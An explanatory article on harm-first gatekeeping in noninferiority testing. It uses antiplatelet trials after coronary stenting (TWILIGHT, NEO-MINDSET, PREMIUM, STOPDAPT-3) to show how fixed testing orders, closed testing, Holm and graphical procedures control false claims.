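# Gatekeeping order in noninferiority testing: harm first, then utility

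## What it means to test utility only after harm

Noninferiority testing is a statistical method for showing that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated amount. Researchers use it when the new treatment has some other advantage, usually fewer side effects, and they would accept a small loss of effectiveness in exchange. Such a study has to show both that side effects fall and that the loss of effectiveness is small. With gatekeeping, researchers test one of these claims first and formally test the other only if the first test succeeds. In the harm-first version, they test harm before effectiveness.

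An endpoint is a measure researchers choose in advance to judge the result. The harm endpoint measures the damage a treatment or system does, and the utility endpoint measures whether it still does its job. In a heart trial, the harm endpoint might be major bleeding and the utility endpoint the prevention of heart attacks. In an AI evaluation, they might be compliance with harmful requests and completion of benign tasks.

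### Why the question has two parts

Harm and benefit often come from the same mechanism, as they do in drug treatment after percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI). In PCI, a doctor opens a narrowed coronary artery from inside and usually leaves a small mesh tube, called a stent, to hold it open. Clots can form on the stent and cause a heart attack, so patients take aspirin and a second drug, such as ticagrelor or clopidogrel, to stop blood platelets from clumping. But platelets also stop bleeding, so the drugs that protect against clots make bleeding more likely. Doctors no longer consider this bleeding minor, because studies have linked it to a lasting increase in the risk of death, about as large as the increase after a heart attack.

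An obvious remedy is to stop one of the drugs after a few months. Less drug should mean less bleeding. It may also mean less protection, and a trial that counted only bleeds would miss this entirely (a trial of stopping every drug would look splendid on that measure). The worry is a practical one. The American College of Cardiology's *Ticagrelor With Aspirin or Alone in High-Risk Patients After Coronary Intervention* cites a trial named STOPDAPT-2 ACS, in which patients who went down to clopidogrel alone after one month appeared to have more ischemic events, mainly heart attacks, than patients who took two drugs for twelve. (Ischemia is a shortage of blood supply to a tissue, and ischemic events are the heart attacks and strokes that follow from it.)

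### The TWILIGHT trial

TWILIGHT, which Mehran and Baber (2019) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tested dropping aspirin from the combination of ticagrelor and aspirin. In *Ticagrelor with aspirin or alone in high-risk patients after coronary intervention*, Baber, Dangas and colleagues (2016) had hypothesized that ticagrelor alone would be superior on bleeding and noninferior on ischemic events.

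The investigators enrolled 9,006 patients at 187 sites in 11 countries, all at high risk of bleeding or clotting after PCI. Everyone took ticagrelor and aspirin for three months. Then 1,887 patients left the study, most because they had not kept to the treatment and some because they had already bled badly or had a heart attack. The investigators randomly assigned the other 7,119 to a further year of ticagrelor plus aspirin (3,564) or ticagrelor plus a placebo (3,555). The patients, their doctors and the committee that classified the bleeds and heart attacks did not know who was getting aspirin. The results therefore apply to people who have already taken both drugs for three months without serious trouble, a narrower group than everyone who receives a stent.

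The harm endpoint was a patient's first clinically relevant bleed, meaning type 2, 3 or 5 on a standard scale from 0 (no bleeding) to 5 (fatal bleeding). The composite utility endpoint was the first occurrence of death from any cause, nonfatal heart attack or nonfatal stroke. Both endpoints count bad events, so lower numbers are better.

Over the year, 141 patients (4.0%) on ticagrelor alone had a qualifying bleed, against 250 (7.1%) on ticagrelor plus aspirin. The more severe bleeds (types 3 and 5) occurred in 34 patients on ticagrelor alone and 69 on both drugs. Death, heart attack or stroke occurred in 135 patients on ticagrelor alone and 137 on both drugs, 3.9% of each group. A later analysis, *Impact of ticagrelor with or without aspirin on total and recurrent bleeding* (Baber, Cao and colleagues, 2025), counted repeat events as well as first ones and found similar results, with 148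 bleeds against 278 and 155 ischemic events against 159.

### How to read a verdict off an interval

Chance alone would make two groups of 3,500 patients differ a little, even if the aspirin did nothing. Researchers usually deal with this by using a hypothesis test, which starts from a null hypothesis, the claim they hope to reject. In the simplest case, the null hypothesis is that the treatment has no effect on the endpoint. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Before the study, the researchers fix a threshold, alpha, and they reject the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. Alpha is the probability of a false positive they will accept.

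The FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the most common values of alpha as 0.05 for a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction, and 0.025 for a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. If a treatment has no benefit, a one-sided alpha of 0.025 limits the chance of claiming one to at most 1 in 40. The two conventions are nearly the same in practice, because a two-sided alpha of 0.05 leaves 0.025 on the favourable side.

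A 95% confidence interval gives the same information in a more readable form. It is the range of possible true differences that a two-sided test at 0.05 would not reject. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

In TWILIGHT, the difference in bleeding between the arms (ticagrelor alone minus ticagrelor plus aspirin) was −3.08 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.15 to −2.01. The whole interval lies below zero, so the test for superiority succeeds and shows that ticagrelor alone causes less bleeding. Dropping the aspirin prevented bleeding in about 31 of every thousand patients over the year, with a 95% interval from 20 to 42.

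The noninferiority test has a different null hypothesis. Write d for the true difference in the percentage of patients who suffer an event, new option minus old, and M for the noninferiority margin, the largest loss that the researchers accept in advance. The two tests are then:

- superiority: the null hypothesis is d ≥ 0, and the study succeeds if the upper end of the interval is below 0;
- noninferiority: the null hypothesis is d ≥ M, and the study succeeds if the upper end of the interval is below M.

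So the noninferiority test begins by supposing that the new option *is* unacceptably worse, and the data have to overturn that. (When the utility endpoint counts successes instead of bad events, the signs flip and the lower end of the interval decides.)

TWILIGHT's margin was 1.6 percentage points, which Mehran and Baber describe as consistent with the margins of earlier trials. The observed difference in death, heart attack or stroke was −0.06 points, with a 95% interval from −0.97 to 0.84. Ticagrelor alone was noninferior because the upper end of the interval is below 1.6. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, and this one is 1.81 points wide, so the standard error is about 0.46. The estimate is 1.66 points below the margin, or about 3.6 standard errors, which gives a rough one-sided p-value near 0.0002. This is consistent with the P<0.001 that Mehran and Baber report.

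Medical papers usually also report a hazard ratio, which is the event rate in one arm divided by the rate in the other, so "no difference" is 1 instead of 0. For bleeding, the hazard ratio was 0.56 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.68), a 44% lower rate. For death, heart attack or stroke, it was 0.99 (0.78 to 1.25).

Mehran and Baber conclude that ticagrelor alone brought "no higher risk of death, myocardial infarction, or stroke", but the test supports only the weaker claim that any increase is smaller than 1.6 percentage points. The confidence interval lowers that limit to about 0.84 points, or roughly eight extra patients per thousand. Many doctors would gladly accept an increase of that size in exchange for 31 fewer bleeds per thousand, though it depends on how bad the bleeds are.

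### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A test that finds no significant difference between two treatments does not show that they are about equally good, so it cannot replace the margin. As the FDA guidance points out, failing to reject a null hypothesis does not make it true, and the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

In TWILIGHT, for example, 16 patients on ticagrelor alone had an ischemic stroke (a stroke caused by a clot), against eight on ticagrelor plus aspirin. The hazard ratio was 2.00, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 4.67. The interval includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes a rate more than four times as high. These results do not show that the stroke risk was unchanged, and Mehran and Baber do not claim that they do. They write that 24 strokes are too few for a conclusion. The noninferiority finding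 applies to the composite of death, heart attack and stroke, not to each component. In that composite, the lower count of deaths (34 against 45) helped offset the higher count of strokes.

Suppose a small trial has 200 patients in each arm, and 8 in each (4%) have an ischemic event. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −3.8 to +3.8 points, so the true increase in events could still be more than twice TWILIGHT's margin. The difference is not significant, and the trial does not show noninferiority. If "no significant difference" were the standard, a researcher could meet it most easily by running a trial too small to detect a real difference.

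The opposite combination can also occur. Suppose a very large trial (also invented) finds an increase of 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.3. The new treatment is significantly worse because the interval lies entirely above zero, but it is also noninferior at a margin of 1.6 because the interval lies entirely below 1.6. Both results can hold because the loss is real but smaller than the amount the researchers had agreed to tolerate.

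Sloppy trial conduct can hide a real difference in a noninferiority test, just as a small sample can under the "no significant difference" standard. Patients who never take their assigned treatment make the two arms look more alike, which makes superiority harder to show and noninferiority easier. In TWILIGHT, the bleeding analysis covered all 7,119 patients as randomized, while the ischemic analysis covered the 7,039 who had no major deviations from the protocol.

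### The gate and the four outcomes

Each of the two tests can succeed or fail, so a study can end in four ways. The table uses TWILIGHT's margin of 1.6 points. The intervals in the first row are from TWILIGHT, and the others are invented. The last column shows what the researchers could formally claim if they had committed to testing harm first.

| Less harm shown? | Utility loss below the margin? | Intervals for harm; utility (points) | Formal claim under a harm-first order |
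|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −4.15 to −2.01; −0.97 to 0.84 | Less harmful, and noninferior on utility |
| Yes | No | −4.15 to −2.01; −0.4 to 2.2 | Less harmful; an unacceptable loss of utility remains possible |
| No | Yes | −1.3 to 0.5; −0.97 to 0.84 | None; the utility result is descriptive |
| No | No | −1.3 to 0.5; −0.4 to 2.2 | None; the utility result is descriptive |

A "no" in either column means that the study did not establish the point, though the point may still be true. In the second row, for instance, the true loss of utility might well be zero. A descriptive result is an estimate that researchers report without a formal claim. They still publish the interval for readers to interpret, but they may not use it to claim noninferiority. With this restriction, the fixed order limits the chance of a false claim across the two tests together.

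TWILIGHT falls in the first row, though it is less certain whether the trial had a formal gate. Mehran and Baber call bleeding the primary endpoint and the ischemic composite the "key secondary" one, a ranking that often goes with a gate, but their account of the statistical analysis gives no rule that makes the second test depend on the first. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *TWILIGHT Study* (2015) lists a "primary bleeding endpoint" and a "primary ischemic endpoint" side by side. It is safest to treat the trial as an example of the two questions, not as proof of how its investigators ordered them. A gate would not have changed the verdicts, because the bleeding result easily passed its test.

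The third row may seem odd to a newcomer, but something close to it happened in GLOBAL LEADERS, an earlier trial. Patients took ticagrelor and aspirin for one month and then ticagrelor alone for 23 months, while a comparison group took the conventional two drugs for a year and then aspirin alone for a year. According to the review *Short dual antiplatelet therapy and dual antiplatelet therapy de-escalation after primary percutaneous intervention*, the new regimen met the criterion for noninferiority on death and heart attack, but severe bleeding hardly changed (2.04% against 2.12%). The match is rough because the trial was designed to show fewer deaths and heart attacks, and it did not require a reduction in bleeding first. If it had, the bleeding test would have failed, and the finding that patients were about as well protected on ticagrelor alone would have been reported as an estimate,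 without a formal claim of noninferiority.

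## How a fixed testing order limits false claims

A study that tests both harm and utility has two chances to make a false claim. Suppose the new treatment is no less harmful than the old one and also loses too much utility. Each test, at a one-sided alpha of 0.025, can succeed by luck 2.5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that neither produces a false claim is 0.975 × 0.975, or about 0.95, so the probability of at least one false claim is about 5%. By the FDA's calculation, that probability rises to about 7% with three endpoints and 22% with ten. Correlation between endpoints may lower these figures but does not remove the problem.

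The familywise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim among all the hypotheses in the study's formal plan. *graphMTP* (Le, Yi and He, 2026), which describes software for planning such tests, defines "strong" control as keeping this rate at or below alpha under every combination of true and false null hypotheses. Researchers need strong control because they do not know which null hypotheses are true.

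A harm-first gate is a fixed-sequence procedure with two steps. It gives strong control of the familywise error rate even though each step uses the full 0.025. Two tests at that level would ordinarily carry a higher chance of a false claim than one.

### The proof by cases

The harm null is the hypothesis that the new option is no less harmful, and the utility null is the hypothesis that its utility is lower by at least the noninferiority margin.

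If the harm null is true, the researchers can reach the utility test only by rejecting that null, which is already a false claim. So any study that makes a false claim makes one about harm, and this happens with probability at most 0.025. A false claim about utility may follow, but it doesn't raise the familywise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one false claim.

If the harm null is false and the utility null is true, a claim of less harm is correct, so the only possible false claim is noninferiority. That claim requires the harm test to succeed and the utility p-value to be 0.025 or less. The second condition alone has a probability of at most 0.025, so the error rate can't exceed 0.025. If the harm test succeeds 90% of the time and the endpoints are independent, the error rate is at most 0.9 × 0.025, or 0.0225.

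If both nulls are false, there is no false claim to make, so the familywise error rate never exceeds 0.025.

The argument holds whatever the correlation between the two endpoints. This is useful because both are usually measured in the same patients, and a frail patient may be prone to both bleeding and heart attacks.

The argument extends to longer sequences. Making any false claim requires rejecting the first true null in the order, so the probability of any false claim is at most alpha. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, a trial protocol for an AI coach meant to reduce anxiety in elite athletes, uses a sequence of four hypotheses, each tested at the full two-sided 0.05 level. The investigators will stop formal testing at the first failure and report the later results descriptively.

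### The same result from closed testing

The fixed sequence is one case of closed testing, a general method that Hommel (1988) traces to Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel (1976). Closed testing shows how the fixed sequence relates to its main alternatives.

With two endpoints, closed testing adds a third hypothesis, the joint null, under which the harm null and the utility null are both true. The researchers choose a test at level alpha for each of the three hypotheses. They may then claim:

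- less harm, if their tests reject both the joint null and the harm null;
- noninferiority on utility, if their tests reject both the joint null and the utility null.

If both individual nulls are true, the joint null is also true, and researchers can make a false claim only by rejecting it. If only one individual null is true, they can make a false claim only by rejecting that one. In each case, the probability of that rejection is at most alpha, so the probability of a false claim is also at most alpha.

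The researchers can choose how to test the joint null. Suppose they base that test only on the harm p-value, rejecting the joint null when this p-value is at most 0.025. They can then claim less harm whenever the harm p-value is at most 0.025, and noninferiority whenever both p-values are at most 0.025. These are the rules of the fixed sequence, which Maurer, Hothorn and Lehmacher (1995) set out for hypotheses ordered in advance.

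Investigators could instead reject the joint null when either p-value is at most 0.0125. The probability of a false rejection is at most 0.0125 + 0.0125, so this test also has level 0.025. It leads to the Holm procedure, which divides the joint null's alpha equally between harm and utility, whereas the fixed sequence assigns all of it to harm.

Applying closed testing directly becomes laborious as the number of hypotheses grows, because *m* hypotheses have 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two hypotheses and 1,023 for ten. Step-by-step rules such as the fixed sequence give the same results with far fewer tests.

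### Bonferroni, Holm and the fixed sequence compared

The Bonferroni method divides alpha by the number of endpoints, so with an alpha of 0.025 and two endpoints, each p-value must be at most 0.0125. The Holm procedure first compares the smaller p-value with 0.0125. If that test succeeds, it compares the larger p-value with 0.025. Holm therefore supports every claim that Bonferroni supports and sometimes one more. Like the fixed sequence, both methods limit false claims under any correlation between the endpoints.

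The table applies the three methods to invented one-sided p-values.

| p for harm; p for utility | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed sequence, harm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020; 0.020 | No claim | No claim | Less harm and noninferiority |
| 0.001; 0.020 | Less harm | Less harm and noninferiority | Less harm and noninferiority |
| 0.030; 0.001 | Noninferiority | Noninferiority | No claim |

The fixed sequence works best when both results are fairly good, because neither has to meet the stricter 0.0125 threshold. It works worst when the harm test narrowly fails and the utility test passes easily. In the last row, a harm p-value of 0.024 instead of 0.030 would have allowed both claims.

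The FDA gives an example in which the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the next has a p-value of 0.001. Under a fixed sequence, the second result does not count as statistically significant because the first test failed, although it would pass a Bonferroni correction. Critics find this arbitrary. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes*, a critique of classical statistical tests, objects that the same result can be significant in one order and untestable in another, and that the procedure discards knowledge researchers worked to collect.

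A fixed order can block a formal claim for an endpoint with a p-value of 0.001 because an earlier endpoint failed. The objection that this p-value is equally strong evidence wherever the endpoint stands in the list is correct, and proving that the procedure controls error rates doesn't resolve it. But researchers can still report the result descriptively, and in return the first endpoint is tested at the full alpha. Which endpoint should have that advantage is a separate question.

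A compromise is to divide alpha unequally, using a weighted version of Holm. Suppose researchers give 0.021 to harm and 0.004 to utility, and a success on either endpoint passes its share to the other. This split would allow both claims in the first two rows of the table and noninferiority in the third, so it matches the best of the three methods in every row. However, the split was easy to find because the p-values were already known, and it does worse with some others. With p-values of 0.023 for harm and 0.020 for utility, the fixed sequence allows both claims, but this split allows neither. The split also lets researchers claim noninferiority after the harm test has failed, which a harm-first order is meant to prevent.

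The Hochberg procedure would also allow both claims in the first row. It starts from the larger p-value, and if that is below 0.025, both endpoints succeed. But the FDA notes that the procedure can fail to control the rate of false claims when the endpoints are negatively correlated.

### A claim that needs both endpoints

If researchers want to make only the joint claim that the new option is less harmful and noninferior on utility, they can test each endpoint at 0.025, in either order, with no correction for multiple testing.

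The combined claim is false if at least one of the two nulls is true. The researchers must reject both nulls to make the claim, so they can make it falsely only by rejecting a true null, which has a probability of at most 0.025. This is known as the intersection-union argument. In practice, they compare the larger p-value with 0.025. P-values of 0.020 and 0.020 therefore support the combined claim, but 0.030 and 0.001 do not, whichever endpoint is tested first.

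Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, apply this argument, which they credit to Berger (1982), to the claim that a treatment is beneficial under all six of a trial's planned ways of ranking and scoring its outcomes. Their simulated trials had 150 or 300 patients in each arm. When the treatment had no effect, the test wrongly supported this claim in 0.8% and 0.6% of trials, respectively, well below the permitted 2.5%. When one of the six analyses was slightly unfavourable and the others were favourable, the error rates were 2.5% and 2.3%.

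The low error rates in the no-effect simulations don't justify relaxing the thresholds. For co-primary endpoints, which must all succeed for the study to succeed, some statisticians have suggested testing each at 0.06 or 0.07 instead of 0.05. The FDA rejects this because it weakens the evidence on each endpoint. The same danger appears in the simulations with one unfavourable analysis. If a drug greatly reduces bleeding but gives up too much protection, the bleeding test will nearly always succeed, so the error rate for the combined claim will be almost as high as the utility test's alpha.

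A fixed sequence and a pair of co-primary endpoints require the same evidence for the combined claim. The fixed sequence also allows a claim about the first endpoint alone, so the order matters only when the first test succeeds and the second fails.

### Gates as graphs

When a gate has several endpoints, serial gatekeeping requires all of them to succeed before researchers can test the next group, while parallel gatekeeping requires only one. *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multiarm, Multiple Endpoint, Two‐Stage Designs* describes a schizophrenia trial that suits a parallel gate. The trial compared two doses of a drug with a control, and success with either dose on the main symptom score would count as success for the trial. The investigators would then want to test a secondary score.

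Statisticians often draw these plans as graphs. Each hypothesis is a box with its own share of alpha, and arrows show where the share goes if the test succeeds. The harm-first sequence has one arrow:

```
At the start:              Harm [0.025] ----1----> Utility [0]

After harm succeeds:                               Utility [0.025]
```

The number on each arrow is the fraction of a hypothesis's alpha that moves along it when that hypothesis succeeds. The receiving hypothesis adds this amount to the alpha it already has. Here, if harm succeeds, utility's alpha becomes 0 + 0.025 × 1 = 0.025. If harm fails, utility's alpha stays at zero, so utility cannot succeed whatever its p-value. The Holm procedure starts with 0.0125 in each box and has an arrow in each direction. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) treats Holm, gatekeeping and closed testing as one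 family of procedures, in which rejecting some hypotheses can make the rest easier to reject.

Le and colleagues work through a graph that acts as a parallel gate. Applied to harm and utility, the graph could start with an alpha of 0.0125 for each of two harm endpoints and zero for a utility endpoint. If one harm endpoint succeeds, half its alpha would pass to the other harm endpoint, raising it to 0.01875, and half to utility, raising it to 0.00625. If the other harm endpoint then succeeds, all its alpha would pass to utility, which would reach the full 0.025.

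Suppose the p-values are 0.005 and 0.300 for the two harm endpoints and 0.004 for utility. Under this parallel gate, the researchers could claim an improvement on one harm and noninferiority on utility. Under a serial gate, they would test both harm endpoints at 0.025 and stop if either failed. The parallel gate is easier to pass, but a treatment that reduces one kind of harm and increases another can pass it.

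The proof of the error guarantee for a graph extends the proof by cases. Before the first false claim, the researchers have rejected only false nulls, so the true nulls' shares of alpha add up to at most 0.025. The probability of rejecting at least one true null at its share is no more than the sum of those shares, however the tests are correlated.

### Why a branching path must split alpha

The argument that a fixed order limits false claims fails if researchers use the full alpha for several tests in parallel instead of passing it from one test to the next. They may be tempted to do so when a success makes two further tests worthwhile.

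Suppose a study first tests whether the new option is noninferior on harm, meaning that any added harm is within a stated margin. If that test succeeds, the researchers also want to test whether the new option is less harmful and whether it is noninferior on utility. It seems that each of these two tests can be run at the full 0.025 significance level.

If the two options are equally harmful but the new one loses too much utility, the test of noninferiority on harm will nearly always succeed in a large study, as it should. That leaves two true null hypotheses, and neither test has to succeed before the other can run. If the researchers run both tests at 0.025 and the tests are independent, the probability of a false claim is again about 5%. The FDA uses essentially this case to explain why a branching plan must divide its alpha.

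The researchers could instead test noninferiority on harm, then superiority on harm, then noninferiority on utility, stopping at the first failure. Each test gets the full 0.025, but a treatment that is only noninferior on harm will usually not reach the utility test. Or they could give 0.0125 each to superiority on harm and noninferiority on utility, and let a success on one pass its share to the other. With p-values of 0.020 for superiority and 0.010 for utility, utility succeeds at 0.0125 and superiority then succeeds at 0.025. With 0.020 on both, neither succeeds, though the fixed order would have allowed both claims.

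If harm were the only endpoint, the researchers could test noninferiority and then superiority without dividing alpha. An option that is unacceptably more harmful cannot also be less harmful, so the hypotheses have a natural order.

### What the guarantee needs

The researchers must fix the order before they see the results. If they start with whichever endpoint has the smaller p-value, the first test succeeds whenever *either* p-value is at most 0.025. When both null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, this raises the chance of a false claim back to about 5%. The published analysis would look the same as one whose order was fixed in advance, so readers need a dated plan to tell them apart. The FDA asks sponsors to specify the endpoints and analyses in advance and not to change the plan once they know which patients received which treatment.

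The p-values must also be valid. When a null is true, its p-value should be 0.025 or below no more than 2.5% of the time. Approximate formulas can fail to meet this requirement when a study has very few events. A noninferiority test can also become invalid if researchers choose the margin after seeing the results. If they see a confidence interval that ends at 2.2 points and then choose a margin of 2.5, the test cannot fail. Testing harm first would not correct this.

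Finally, the researchers must make no formal claims after a test fails. If they test utility regardless of the harm result, they are running two unadjusted tests.

### How interim analyses can break it

Many trials include interim analyses, in which researchers examine the data before the trial ends and may stop it early. Testing endpoints in a fixed order, each at full alpha, controls the familywise error rate in a trial with a single final analysis. Hung, Wang and O'Neill (2007) warn in *Statistical considerations for testing multiple endpoints* that it may not do so in a trial with interim analyses.

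The problem arises when the harm null is false and the utility null is true. Suppose the reduction in harm is so large that the harm test succeeds halfway through the trial. The researchers then test utility at 0.025, fail to reject its null, continue the trial, and test utility again at 0.025 at the end. For normally distributed test statistics, the probability that at least one of the two utility tests succeeds by luck is about 4%, even though the researchers tested utility only after the harm test succeeded.

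Testing utility only once may still allow too many false claims. If harm and utility are positively correlated, the harm test tends to succeed early in trials where chance also favours utility, so utility tends to be tested when its results look better than they should. Glimm, Maurer and Bretz (2009), in *Hierarchical testing of multiple endpoints in group‐sequential trials*, show that testing the secondary endpoint at full alpha once the primary has succeeded does not control the error rate.

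The usual remedy is a group-sequential procedure, which sets a separate p-value cutoff for each analysis so that the total chance of a false claim stays within alpha. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) states, based on Glimm and colleagues' work, that both the primary and secondary endpoints need such a procedure. Later work gives cutoffs for more complicated schedules, including trials with more than two analyses, which Tamhane, Gou and colleagues cover in *A gatekeeping procedure to test a primary and a secondary endpoint*.

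At a given date, a harm-first trial may have collected a larger fraction of its planned information on one endpoint than on the other, which complicates testing further. This can happen because the endpoints have different event rates or because the superiority and noninferiority tests use different groups of patients, according to *Hierarchical Testing of a Primary and a Secondary Endpoint*. TWILIGHT's final analysis used different groups for the two kinds of test.

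Le and colleagues give an example of a safe design. The primary hypothesis, here called harm, has three planned analyses and a total alpha of 0.025. The secondary hypothesis, here called utility, has only one analysis, at the end. The p-values are illustrative.

| Analysis | Share of planned information | Endpoint | p-value | Cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | Harm | 0.090 | 0.00191 | Continue |
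| 2 | 73% | Harm | 0.006 | 0.00789 | Success; 0.025 moves to utility |
| 3 | 100% | Utility | 0.020 | 0.02500 | Success |

The first two harm cutoffs are strict and together use only about 0.0085 of the 0.025 allowed for harm. If the harm test had not succeeded by then, the rest would have been available at the final analysis. Utility can use the full 0.025 because it has a single p-value, computed at a time that does not depend on the harm result. Both cases of the proof therefore hold again. The harm cutoffs limit the error when the harm null is true, and the single utility test limits it when only the utility null is true.

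If the researchers also wanted to test utility at the earlier analyses, they would need stricter cutoffs for it. The final cutoff can be only slightly below the total alpha. In another of Le and colleagues' examples, a hypothesis with a total alpha of 0.025 and analyses at 33%, 67% and 100% of the planned information has a final cutoff of about 0.0231.

Correct cutoffs control false claims, but the estimates can still be biased. Trials tend to stop early for success when chance has exaggerated the effect. According to *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (2026), this bias can carry over from the primary endpoint to a positively correlated secondary one, and few researchers use the available corrections.

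## Deciding which endpoint is tested first

A fixed sequence limits false claims equally well in either order and requires the same evidence for the combined claim. The order determines only which endpoint the researchers can claim alone when the other one fails.

### Five designs and their partial claims

Researchers with one harm endpoint and one utility endpoint can choose from five main designs. In the table, a test succeeds if its one-sided p-value is at most 0.025.

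| Design | Both tests succeed | Only harm succeeds | Only utility succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, then utility | Less harm and noninferiority | Less harm | No claim |
| Utility, then harm | Less harm and noninferiority | No claim | Noninferiority |
| Both required | Less harm and noninferiority | No claim | No claim |
| Alpha split equally (Holm) | Both claims, if at least one p-value is at most 0.0125 | Less harm, if its p-value is at most 0.0125 | Noninferiority, if its p-value is at most 0.0125 |
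| One combined endpoint | A claim about the total only | A claim about the total, or none | A claim about the total, or none |

Splitting alpha is the only design that lets researchers make either claim without the other, but it makes the condition for claiming both slightly stricter. With a combined endpoint, researchers count every patient who has a bad event of either kind and run a single test, so they cannot make a formal claim about harm or utility separately.

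Published trials don't always make their design obvious. Strictly, co-primary endpoints must all succeed, but cardiologists also use the term for endpoints they test in sequence. A reader has to look for the rule that connects the two tests.

### NEO-MINDSET: utility first

The NEO-MINDSET trial tested whether patients could stop aspirin almost immediately after stenting, without first taking it with a second drug for a few months. *Early Withdrawal of Aspirin after PCI in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Guimarães, Franken and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 3,410 patients in Brazil who had received stents for a heart attack or unstable angina, a related emergency. Within four days of admission, the investigators randomly assigned patients either to stop aspirin and take only ticagrelor or the similar drug prasugrel, or to take one of these drugs with aspirin for 12 months.

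The utility endpoint was death, heart attack, stroke or an urgent repeat procedure on the treated artery. The harm endpoint was type 2, 3 or 5 bleeding, as in TWILIGHT. In the trial's design paper, *P2Y12 inhibitor monotherapy versus dual antiplatelet therapy* by Guimarães, Franken and colleagues, the investigators planned to test noninferiority on the utility endpoint first, with a margin of 2.5 percentage points, and to test bleeding only if noninferiority was shown. The paper gives no reason for this order.

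| Endpoint | Without aspirin | With aspirin | Difference (95% interval), points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, heart attack, stroke or urgent procedure | 119 patients (7.0%) | 93 patients (5.5%) | 1.47 (−0.16 to 3.10) |
| Bleeding | 33 patients (2.0%) | 82 patients (4.9%) | −2.97 (−4.20 to −1.73) |

The upper end of the utility interval, 3.10, is above the margin, so the investigators could not claim noninferiority. Testing stopped there, and they reported the bleeding result without a formal test. Yet the bleeding estimate is about 4.7 standard errors from zero, which would meet any commonly used significance threshold.

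If the investigators had tested bleeding first, that test would have succeeded and the utility test would still have failed. The combined claim fails in either order, but testing bleeding first would have supported a formal claim that stopping aspirin early reduces bleeding. Because they tested utility first, the trial supports no formal claim.

Whether the extra claim would serve patients better is debatable. Per thousand patients, stopping aspirin was associated with about 30 fewer bleeds and 15 more deaths, heart attacks, strokes or urgent procedures, with a confidence interval extending to 31 more rather than 15. Clots formed in the stents of 12 patients without aspirin and four with it. Giacoppo (2025), in *NEO-MINDSET*, argues that this trade-off may appeal to patients at high risk of bleeding but looks worse for everyone else. Only about a fifth of the patients were at high risk.

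Neither testing order would have revealed the timing of the effects, which may be the most useful finding. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2025), the entire 1.5-point excess in the utility endpoint arose in the first 30 days. The reduction in bleeding was 0.8 points in the first 30 days and 2.2 points afterwards. This suggests keeping aspirin for a month and then stopping it, though the comparison after 30 days is exploratory.

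### PREMIUM: a harsher test of the harm-first claim

PREMIUM is a stronger argument against a stand-alone claim of less harm. The patients at its 69 Japanese centres had the type of heart attack in which a coronary artery is usually completely blocked. The investigators compared low-dose prasugrel alone, started before the stent went in, with prasugrel plus aspirin for 12 months. They tested utility first here too, with a margin of 1.50 on the hazard ratio.

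ConsultantLive's *PREMIUM Trial* reports that death, stroke or heart attack occurred in 124 of 1,109 patients on prasugrel alone (11.0%) and 94 of 1,107 on both drugs (8.5%), for a hazard ratio of 1.34 (interval 1.02 to 1.75). The utility test failed because the interval's upper limit of 1.75 is above the noninferiority margin of 1.50, and the investigators did not test bleeding. Major bleeds occurred in 61 patients (5.6%) on prasugrel alone and 92 (8.4%) on both drugs, for a hazard ratio of 0.66 (0.47 to 0.91).

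If harm had been tested first, the bleeding test would have succeeded, because its whole interval is below 1. The investigators could then have formally claimed that the regimen reduced major bleeding, even though its utility interval is entirely above 1. In NEO-MINDSET, the utility loss might still have been zero, but the PREMIUM data point to a real increase in deaths, strokes and heart attacks. Heart attacks alone were more than twice as common without aspirin (2.9% against 1.3%). The claim about bleeding would be correct, but a doctor who acted on it alone would probably do harm.

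Readers may also forget a result that was left untested. The review *High Bleeding Risk Patients Undergoing Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* discusses PREMIUM alongside an earlier Japanese trial and concludes that leaving out aspirin "does not reduce bleeding" in patients at high bleeding risk. In discussing the two trials, it reports PREMIUM's failed utility test but not its lower bleeding rate. The conclusion may still be right for these patients, since it rests mainly on a subgroup of the earlier trial, but PREMIUM's bleeding result suggests the opposite.

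### STOPDAPT-3: noninferiority without less bleeding

The earlier trial, STOPDAPT-3, had results that were the reverse of those in NEO-MINDSET and PREMIUM. *An Aspirin-Free Versus Dual Antiplatelet Strategy for Coronary Stenting* (2024) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 6,002 patients with an acute coronary syndrome or a high risk of bleeding to prasugrel alone or prasugrel plus aspirin. Treatment started just before PCI, and the groups were compared after one month.

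The trial had two co-primary endpoints. According to the editorial *STOPDAPT-3 subanalysis on prasugrel monotherapy after elective or emergent coronary intervention*, the original hypothesis was that prasugrel alone would be superior on bleeding and noninferior on cardiovascular events. The *CVIT expert consensus document on primary percutaneous coronary intervention* gives the results:

- major bleeding occurred in 4.47% of patients on prasugrel alone and 4.71% on both drugs, a hazard ratio of 0.95 (0.75 to 1.20);
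- cardiovascular events occurred in 4.12% and 3.69%, a hazard ratio of 1.12 (0.87 to 1.45), with a p-value of 0.01 for noninferiority.

The utility test succeeded and the harm test failed. If the claim required both, the trial failed, and the editorial calls it a negative study. Under a harm-first sequence, the investigators would have stopped testing after the bleeding endpoint and reported the cardiovascular result descriptively. A utility-first sequence would have allowed a formal claim of noninferiority. An equal split of alpha would also have allowed that claim, since 0.01 is below 0.0125.

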